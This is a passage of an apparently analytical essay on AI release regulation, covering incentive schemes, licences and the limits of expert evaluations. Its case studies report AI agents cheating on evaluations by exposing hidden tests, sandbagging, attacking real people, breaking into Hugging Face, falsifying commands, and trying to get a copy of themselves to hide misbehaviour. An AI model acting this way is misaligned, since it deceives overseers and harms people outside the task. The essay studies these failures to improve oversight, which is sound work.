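*Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a case closer to an expert's examination. A buyer deals with one seller who alone knows its costs, and a public signal related to those costs appears later. Under certain conditions, the buyer does as well as if it had known the costs from the start. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) restates the reward and fine that Riordan and Sappington used, which match the formulas above when the two probabilities of a favourable signal are *q* and 1 − *q*.

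McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the approach to cases with a continuous range of types, and gave the condition under which a designer can make the profit from private information as small as it likes. The same paper contains their exception to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem for some bargainers with correlated information. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), the correlation can be tiny in many cases. In the last row of the table of stakes, for example, an expert who is right 51% of the time is enough if the developer will risk 255 to obtain a release worth 10.

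With two types, the theorems require only that the expert do better or worse than a coin toss, since an expert who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right. With more types, they also require that no type's probabilities of getting each report be a weighted average of the other types' probabilities.

Suppose the expert still reports only "safe" or "dangerous", but there is a third kind of model, of medium danger, that gets each report half of the time. A safe model gets a "safe" report 90% of the time, and a dangerous model gets one 10% of the time. A developer that claims medium danger should face a bet at even odds, which is fair if the claim is true. If the bet pays out on a "safe" report, a developer with a safe model expects to profit from it, and so has a reason to claim medium danger falsely. If it pays out on a "dangerous" report, a developer with a dangerous model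 has the same reason. Danau and Vinella find that intermediate claims are the main difficulty whenever there are more than two types, because types on either side can gain by making them falsely.

The simplest solution is a more detailed report. Riordan and Sappington's conditions are met if the signal varies in at least as many ways as the seller's type does. Two possible reports can also be enough if one of them becomes steadily more likely across the types and levels off faster than the seller's costs do. This is a reason for regulators to ask an expert to grade a model's capabilities instead of passing or failing the model, at least if developers can apply for something between full release and none.

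### Fines that developers cannot or will not pay

These results seem too strong, because they imply that private information is hardly ever worth anything to the people who have it. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the assumptions that economists usually blame: that the parties care only about average outcomes, not risk, and that both the designer and the parties know the exact probabilities.

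Caps on fines are probably the most serious obstacle in practice. In the running example, an honest developer that gets an unlucky report gains 10 from release and pays a fine of 11.25, so it is worse off than if it had never applied. It may also earn the 10 over several years, while the fine is due at once. A start-up may be unable to pay, and a court or legislature may refuse to let a regulator collect that much from a company that told the truth.

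The claim is still useful when the cap on fines is lower. If fines cannot exceed 5, the regulator can release all the models whose claims the expert confirms and a random 39% of those whose claims the expert contradicts. A liar then expects to gain nothing, and the average gain is about 3.76. A restricted release after a contradictory report might have a similar effect.

The scheme works less well if applying can never leave a developer worse off than not applying. A developer that lies then loses nothing if the expert's report contradicts it, and still gets its release whenever the expert makes a mistake. Every developer therefore claims to be safe, so the regulator can rely only on the report, which gives it an average gain of 3.1. *Auditing and Property Rights* (Iossa and Legros, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion about auditors who assess assets such as electricity networks. When the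 company that runs the asset and the auditor can both walk away after learning its value, the best contract may use the auditor's report and ignore what the company says.

In the running example, the regulator could avoid this by paying developers 1 for admitting that a model is dangerous. Fines of 10 on contradicted claims would cover the payments on average, and every safe model would be released. But a standing offer of payment would give companies a reason to build dangerous models.

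Other evidence may become available later if a released model causes harm. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies a firm that can investigate its product before launch and a regulator that can fine the firm only if harm occurs, up to a cap below the full harm. It shows that simply setting the fine at the cap leads to too little investigation, even if society benefits more from the product than the firm does, as long as the ratio of harm to society's benefit exceeds the ratio of the maximum fine to the firm's profit. In the running example, both benefits are 10, so this condition holds for any cap below the full harm.

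Their alternative is a fine that falls as the evidence of safety gathered before launch gets stronger. The firm doesn't have to make any claim in advance, because fines based on the evidence alone can achieve whatever a more elaborate contract could. The regulator needs to see what evidence the firm had when it launched, and an outside expert could record that. The approach is less helpful for harms so large that the firm would not survive to pay.

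Risk aversion causes similar problems. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof that Cremer and McLean's result fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. In the running example, an honest developer ends up with either 11.25 or −1.25 when the accuracy is 0.9, and either 30 or −20 when it is 0.6. Both gambles are worth 10 on average, but a company that could not survive losing 20 would refuse the second. The regulator could raise the reward to compensate for the risk, but the scheme would then cost more. Large developers with several products can bear such risks more easily than small ones, so high stakes might also favour them.

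### Uncertainty about the expert

If the regulator overestimates the expert's accuracy, the bet can reward lying and penalize honesty. Suppose the regulator sets stakes of 1.25 and 11.25 for an accuracy of 0.9, but the true accuracy is 0.7. A liar then expects to gain 2.5 on the bet, and an honest developer expects to lose 2.5.

A cautious regulator could set the stakes for the lowest accuracy it thinks plausible. If that is 0.7, the fine is 17.5 and the reward 7.5. Lying is unprofitable at any higher accuracy, but the regulator overpays if the expert is better than assumed. At 0.95, honest developers make an average profit of 6.25 on the bet. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) studies this kind of uncertainty in general and finds that a designer can still remove all the profit from private information in some cases, but not when the uncertainty is large enough. If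 the regulator cannot rule out that safe models fail the examination as often as dangerous ones, no bet is sure to work. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) treats a signal with no connection to the truth as the natural worst case, because the designer could make use of any correlation at all.

*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* shows that a seller who doesn't know the probabilities can use samples from the same distribution instead, and doesn't need many. An expert's long record of past cases could provide such samples. But leading AI developers release only a few major models a year, each with new capabilities, and a regulator seldom learns whether a model it blocked was dangerous. The record would mostly show how often models the expert passed went on to cause harm.

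It also matters what the developer knows about the examination. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that Cremer and McLean's result depends on an assumption about which prior beliefs are possible. An important question in the paper is whether a party's expectations about others reveal its own preferences. A developer's expectations about the expert may not reveal them. If the developer knows that the expert's tests miss the kind of attack its model is good at, it expects a "safe" report as confidently as an honest developer does, and it will take the same bet. Even a partial blind spot is enough to make the scheme fail. At the stakes meant for an accuracy of 0.9, a developer that expects its dangerous model to pass half of the time gains an average of 5 from lying.

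The bet raises the rewards for collusion too. Under the full bet, a favourable report turns a fine of 11.25 into a reward of 1.25, so it is worth 12.5 to a developer, compared with 10 when the regulator just follows the report. If the expert's accuracy is 0.6, a favourable report is worth 50. Less accurate experts therefore require larger bets, which give developers more reason to bribe them. In schemes that check rival developers' reports against one another, as the auction theorems do with bidders, the rivals could instead agree beforehand on what to say.

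### Examining only some claims

Examinations are expensive, and a regulator may not need one for every model. It has no reason to check a developer that admits its model is dangerous, since a developer gains nothing by falsely admitting this. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, found the same pattern in price regulation. A firm that wants a higher price will exaggerate its costs, so the regulator should audit firms that report high costs and order refunds to customers if the audit contradicts the report.

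Townsend (1979) studied loans and insurance in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In the loan case, only the borrower knows how well its project did, but the lender can pay to find out for certain. If the contract has to say in advance exactly which outcomes the lender will check, the best contract sets a fixed repayment and has the lender check only when the borrower reports that it cannot pay. This resembles ordinary debt with bankruptcy. Townsend also showed that checking at random can be better for both sides.

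In the running example, the regulator could keep the rule that the claim and the report must agree, but send only some claims of safety to the expert and release the rest unexamined. The larger the fine, the fewer claims the regulator would need to send to deter lying.

| Fine for a contradicted claim | Share of safety claims examined | Safe models wrongly blocked | Average gain before the expert's fees |
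|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 100% | 10% | 3.60 |
| 10 | 56% | 5.6% | 3.78 |
| 40 | 22% | 2.2% | 3.91 |
| 90 | 11% | 1.1% | 3.96 |

Fewer examinations save money and produce fewer false alarms. An honest developer loses an average of 1.11 in every row, but in the last row the loss comes from a rare, very large fine. Random audits therefore reach the limits on fines sooner than a rule that examines everyone.

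The benefits of expert examinations depend on the regulator's willingness to keep paying for them. If the threat of an examination deters developers from lying, every claim is true and the expert never catches anyone, so a regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to stop paying. Once developers notice that the examinations have stopped, they start lying again.

Random audits seem a poor choice for the most dangerous capabilities. They deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous, but they can't deter one that mistakenly believes its model is safe. In the last row of the table, eight out of nine mistaken claims would lead to a release without examination. A thorough examination is also likely to be cheap compared with a release worth billions of dollars. Random checks make more sense for the many smaller claims a developer makes after release, such as how quickly it patches a reported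 jailbreak.

### Which rules for AI can work this way

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this kind to work out which rules a regulator can enforce when AI companies hold private information. In its framework, a company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the company may earn, up to a cap, depending on how its model performs in tests. A rule is enforceable if every company that complies can find a licence that more than repays the fee on average, and no company that breaks the rule can.

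In the running example, suppose the licence permits release, worth 10, only if the expert reports that the model is safe. With an accuracy of 0.9, a developer with a safe model expects to earn 9 and one with a dangerous model expects to earn 1, so any non-refundable fee between 1 and 9 deters only the developer with the dangerous model. The average gain is 3.6, as it was with the fine of 1.11. Unlike a fine, an entry fee is collected before anything goes wrong, so the regulator never has to pursue a bankrupt company.

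Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only for rules that meet two conditions. The first is that if a company mixes several models that each break the rule, by answering each user with one of them at random, the mixture must also break the rule. The second is a technical condition about borderline cases. Regulators can perfectly enforce only these rules through incentives based on test results.

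A company can usually pass a checklist by combining models that would each fail it. Suppose a regulator requires that a model give dangerous help in no more than 10% of tests on hacking and no more than 10% of tests on biology. One model helps in 16% of the hacking tests and none of the biology tests, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A company that sends half of its users to each model scores 8% on both lists and passes, although it has improved neither model. The regulator can't refuse this company without also refusing an honest one whose single model scores 8% on both, because their test results look the same.

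Averages are especially misleading about danger. An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again until the request reaches the model that will help.

Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can forbid every mixture of forbidden models and accept that it will reject some companies that comply. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted total. A limit of 15% on the sum of the two scores would exclude both of the models above and any mixture of them, but it would also exclude the honest company's model, which scores 8% on each.

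In a simulation, a company alternated between three models, each with a forbidden pattern of results. A regulator that tested the results against each pattern separately gave the company a profitable licence, while one that tested against all mixtures of the patterns did not. Singh and colleagues also tried their licences on two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds. One had learned to rely on the photograph's background, and the other had been trained not to. As test results accumulated, the licence of the classifier trained to ignore the background rose to the cap of 250, while the other classifier's licence never earned back its fee of 15.

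These experiments support the theory for cases where companies want their models to do well in tests, but a company wants its model to do badly in a test for a dangerous capability. In the theory, a company's type is the pattern of results its model produces. If a dangerous model's capability reliably stays hidden in tests, its company therefore has the same type as one with a safe model, and the regulator cannot separate the two with any menu of licences.

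## How an expert learns what a model can do

To examine a model, an expert has to agree with both sides on a claim to test, get access to the right version of the model, draw out its best performance, score the results and work out how much harm they imply. A mistake at any of these five steps can make the expert miss a dangerous model. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the expert catches only 77% of dangerous models. In the running example, that lowers the average gain from 4 to about 2.9, even if the expert never raises a false alarm. If each step goes right 90% of the time, the expert catches 59% and the gain is just under 2.

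| Step | What can go wrong | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The expert tests one version or setting, and people assume the result covers the others | Usually understates the danger |
| Access | The expert cannot reach the version or records that would reveal the capability | Understates the danger |
| Best performance | The prompts, tools or budget are too weak, or the model holds back | Understates the danger |
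| Scoring | The model cheats, or the test is too easy or too short | Either direction |
| Inference to harm | Real attackers do better or worse than the test suggests | Either direction |

Most of these errors make a model look safer than it is, so they tend to add up instead of cancelling out.

### Agreeing on the claim

A claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks leaves open questions such as which version of the model it covers, which safeguards are on, and how skilled the user is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. A company runs many models, and the one it submits may be the safest. The company may also loosen a filter or add a new tool after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when running inside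 a larger program that links many actions together. Strong safeguards on a product do little good if someone can steal the model and run it without them.

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get. It is a mistake to treat the result as a description of the public product, because finding out what an ordinary user would get requires a test with the safeguards on.

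During an AISI hacking test, agents running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a person to approve it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes AISI's follow-up study, in which researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. Anthropic's own analysis of the incident concluded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A regulator deciding on a release would need to know about both the model's behaviour, which AISI studied, and the monitoring around it, which Anthropic addressed.

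### Levels of access

Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets them send requests to the developer's servers and read the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers often need more. They want a version without safeguards, because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. They also need to know exactly which version they are testing, since a developer could otherwise submit one version and sell another. Access to the model's internal calculations allows more powerful tests, such as an automated search for inputs that defeat the safeguards.

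Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Time | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
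| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Months | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | The internals of every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Full access for several teams, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Continuous | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

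By January 2026, auditors had run only early pilots of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, so a clean result should not greatly reassure a regulator that suspects the company of hiding something.

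Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. An expert would have had to start long before the dispute to reach that level before it ended.

Testers can also lose access that depends on goodwill. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, and made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by early October AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its access still depends on voluntary agreements.

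### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If a tester does it badly, the model fails at tasks that a more skilled or patient attacker could get it to complete.

Token budgets are one reason for this. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability. Its February 2026 estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but an attacker can use more. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and found that the record of a single agent's work often ran to many millions of tokens (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

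Testers also have to decide how many of an attacker's tools to give the model. In the Mythos 5 incident, AISI had provided internet access to match what an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests afterwards. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Those precautions seem clearly right, but a model may score lower under them than it would if an attacker were using it.

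Finally, a model that recognises a test could in principle fail it on purpose. When the research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reasoning about the test environment. An AAL-2 auditor would look for signs of deliberate failure in the model's internals, but Brundage and colleagues class such behaviour as difficult to detect.

### Scoring the results

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring, even when the expert has fairly good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it submitted interim work containing code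 that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

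METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The last credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

How an expert should treat a stolen answer also depends on the claim being tested. The answer is no evidence that the model can do days of research work, but it is some evidence that the model can get around security controls.

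METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a sensible judgement, though less independent than a measurement of its own would have been. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is also below "High", the threshold beneath Critical. METR's conclusion is compatible with this claim but does not confirm it.

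A test can also be too easy. Help Net Security reports that two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored close to 100% on AISI's hacking tasks. Scores that high cannot show how much more a model could do. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to be challenging for years now become too easy within months. Harder tests avoid the problem for a while. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, so the test can still measure improvement.

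Tests with few tasks give imprecise scores. CAISI gave its cyber score for the Chinese model Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval because the score came from a single set of 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, its score has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points.

### From capability to harm

A model may answer expert questions about biology and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading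 AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received training only in safety and the use of AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17% within that interval.

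The upper end of that interval is eleven times the lower end. If harm rose in proportion to the number of novices who succeed, the uncertainty left by this trial, the largest public one of its kind, would be about as large as the tenfold difference between a harm of 2 and a harm of 20 in the running example.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. So AI probably helped a little, and the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on novices.

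The study may understate the danger today because it used models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable. The participants also often struggled to get accurate answers, especially about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and a trained biologist might have done better. But if the claim is about novices, these difficulties are part of what the study needs to measure and shouldn't count as a testing error.

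The trial took eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. A regulator and a developer disputing a release will not wait that long, so an expert will usually have to estimate harm from older trials of weaker models.

### What each side wants to keep secret

A developer wants to protect the model's weights, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards, which would help attackers as well as competitors. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the expert also has information to protect. If the developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model on them. On an ordinary test, this makes a model look more capable than it is. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer could train the model to refuse or fail those questions to make it look safer. Questions about hacking or weapons may also be sensitive in themselves.

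New tests are therefore valuable. CAISI, which the US government recently renamed CAISSI, worked with the company Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions with harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive who stresses that models have never been exposed to the questions. But whenever a tester uses a developer's API, the questions pass through the developer's servers.

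Running the test inside secure hardware of the kind Stephenson and colleagues proposed for bargaining could protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, according to Brundage and colleagues, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use. Some conflicts have simpler solutions. For example, a developer could give each version of a model an arbitrary serial number, so the expert could check that the tested version is the one on sale without learning anything about how the developer built it.

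Confidentiality rules also affect what a developer is willing to show. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI might well have withheld these if METR had been free to publish everything. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. They informally understood that the review was only to check for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

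A developer's power to veto publication makes a favourable report less informative, even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't be sure that an unfavourable report would have been published. The veto does less harm if the regulator knows about the examination from the start and can treat a missing report as a sign of unfavourable findings.

Different rules for different readers would help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator get the full one. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) go further and propose that developers tell government institutes about early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they find them. The institutes would classify the information if necessary. This early notice would give testers more time. However, a developer that expects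 its regulator to see everything has less reason to be open with the expert, and the public can't check a classified finding.

The regulator may have secrets as well, such as the suspicion in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An expert without clearance to see such intelligence can assess the model but not the threat.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation gave outsiders much deeper access than an API provides. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood, all unpaid, spent six days at the company over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 records of the agents'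 work, including their unedited reasoning. They also had access to 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and agreed to seven questions. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked it.

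The experts, who had planned to stay for only two days, first worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196 records from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether these were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the records for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other experts could use the same check when a developer selects the evidence.

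From this material they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They found that about 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and that the test instructions limited agents to one specified weakness in the target software. The agents had also written that they wanted to learn how the test was scored, which was evidence of motive.

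The investigators also could not test whether the research model would do the same again, because they had no way to run it. Agents had falsified commands in about 7% of the records. The falsified commands the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although some of the attacking agents were copies of that model. They admit that it made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

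The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those points. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes, could take weeks or months.

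So the investigation is strong evidence about what happened in one week of July, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do next, which matters more to a regulator deciding on a release.

### When two assessors disagree

In the summer of 2026 the American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June for anyone to download. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. AISI tested only its hacking ability. On narrow tasks it found the model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and on a second measure similar to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The model was about four, six or seven months behind the American companies, depending on the test.

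These findings concern different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. But the size of the gap matters in a release dispute because it limits how long blocking an American model would be useful. A regulator that quoted only the seven-month figure would overstate that time.

Opinions differ more sharply on how quickly hacking ability is growing. AISI describes the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it has seen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, sees no sudden jump. It cites a software engineering test on which forecasters had predicted a score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of the year, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos.

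AISI's evidence seems better on this point, because fixing software is a different skill from attacking it, and a test on which models already score 80% has little room to show a jump. The choice of test also affects AISI's own results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it doesn't weaken AISI's claim, which covers both models.

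If two experts disagree, the parties should first check whether both experts tested the same claim on the same version of the model, with the same budget. If they didn't, a third opinion will not help much.

### Which questions an expert can settle

An expert can settle many questions about the model, probably including the narrow question in June of whether the Amazon bypass offered more than rival models did. But an expert who searches for a capability and finds nothing can only report how likely the search was to find it if it existed.

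The expert can only inform the decision about how much harm a capability would cause. The biology trial narrowed the range of estimates for one kind of user and one generation of models, but the rest of the answer depends largely on conditions outside the laboratory.

Experts can easily end up deciding how much harm to accept without meaning to, though that is not a technical question. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that test results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. That conclusion depends partly on evidence and partly on a decision about how much doubt to accept.

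An expert can leave that decision to the regulator by reporting a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose the expert examines the model in the running example and concludes that there is an 80% chance it is safe. The expected harm is then 5.6 and the benefit is 10. A regulator that gives harm and benefit equal weight should release the model, while one that counts harm twice as heavily should block it. If the expert had reported only "safe", the second regulator would have released a model that it should have blocked by its own standards.

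## Known bias and honest reporting

An expert who reports a probability can still deliberately misstate it. Suppose the expert who puts the chance that the model is safe at 80% works for a safety non-profit and counts harm twice as heavily as benefit, while the regulator weighs them equally. The expert would want a chance of at least 83% before a release, but the regulator would release the model if the expert honestly reported 80%. The expert can prevent the release by reporting 50%.

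A regulator that knows roughly what the expert wants can allow for the expert's bias. How much it still learns from the expert depends on how far apart their aims are.

### Why a biased expert has to be vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who makes a decision that affects them both. They proved that a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's in effect reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

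In a version of Goltsman and colleagues' set-up for mediators, a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants restrictions to match the danger, and the expert always wants them stricter by *b*. If the regulator believed the expert's exact figures, the expert would add *b* to each one. The regulator would learn to subtract *b*, the expert would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

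Broad categories work better because exaggerating would then lead to stricter restrictions than even the expert wants. If the expert's bias *b* is 0.1, it can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The regulator sets restrictions at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert that finds a danger of 0.2 wants restrictions of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".

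| Extra strictness the expert wants (*b*) | Categories the regulator can believe | Share of the loss from ignorance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

These are the best cases. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, notes that here too there is always an equilibrium in which nobody listens.

The categories also differ in width. If *b* is 0.05, the lowest category runs from 0 to 0.13 and the highest from 0.47 to 1. An expert that leans towards caution can therefore reassure the regulator fairly precisely, but its warnings have to be vague.

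Asking an expert for a probability or a detailed grade works well only if the expert's aims are close to the regulator's. A government institute probably comes closest, at least if it shares the regulator's view of acceptable harm. If a non-profit is somewhat stricter than the regulator, the regulator might still believe its report if it uses only two or three broad grades. The regulator learns nothing from the grades of a rival company that wants the model blocked whatever it finds, or from those of a developer that always wants release. An expert that has to show its evidence has less room to exaggerate, so a rival that can demonstrate an attack is still worth listening to.

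### A cautious expert in the running example

Bias can also affect how much evidence an expert wants before it clears a model. An expert that worries more about missed dangers than about false alarms will wrongly flag more safe models and miss fewer dangerous ones. Suppose it flags 20% of safe models and misses 2% of dangerous ones. If the regulator follows its reports, the average gain is

½ × 0.8 × 8 − ½ × 0.02 × 10 = 3.1.

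That is exactly what an unbiased expert with error rates of 10% achieves. The cautious expert's clearance is more reassuring, because it leaves only a 2.4% chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 10% for the unbiased expert. But the cautious expert's warnings are less informative, since 17% of the models it flags are safe. A lenient expert with the cautious expert's two error rates reversed is worth 2.92.

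If the regulator counts harm twice as heavily as benefit, the cautious expert is worth 2.1 to the regulator and the unbiased expert is worth 1.2. The lenient expert is worth nothing, because the regulator would do better to block every model than to follow that expert's reports.

The regulator's initial beliefs matter as well. The next table goes back to equal weights.

| Chance that a model is dangerous | Value of the cautious expert | Value of the unbiased expert | Value of the lenient expert |
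|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that thinks 90% of models are dangerous would block them all no matter what the unbiased expert reported. But if the cautious expert clears a model, the regulator's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls to 18%, low enough to allow its release. The political scientist Randall Calvert similarly argued in 1985 that political advice is most likely to change a decision when it goes against the adviser's known leaning.

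By the same logic, an optimistic regulator should give the most weight to a warning from someone inclined to approve. Amazon's complaint in June deserved some of this extra weight because the company was an investor in Anthropic, although it also builds its own AI models.

The regulator can benefit from an expert's bias only if it knows the direction of that bias. If the pessimistic regulator thought the expert was equally likely to be cautious or lenient, it would still see a 53% chance of danger after a clearance and would keep blocking.

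### Whom the other side will believe

The developer also has to believe the expert when the expert advises it to give way. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that the only mediator a side will believe may be one biased in its favour.

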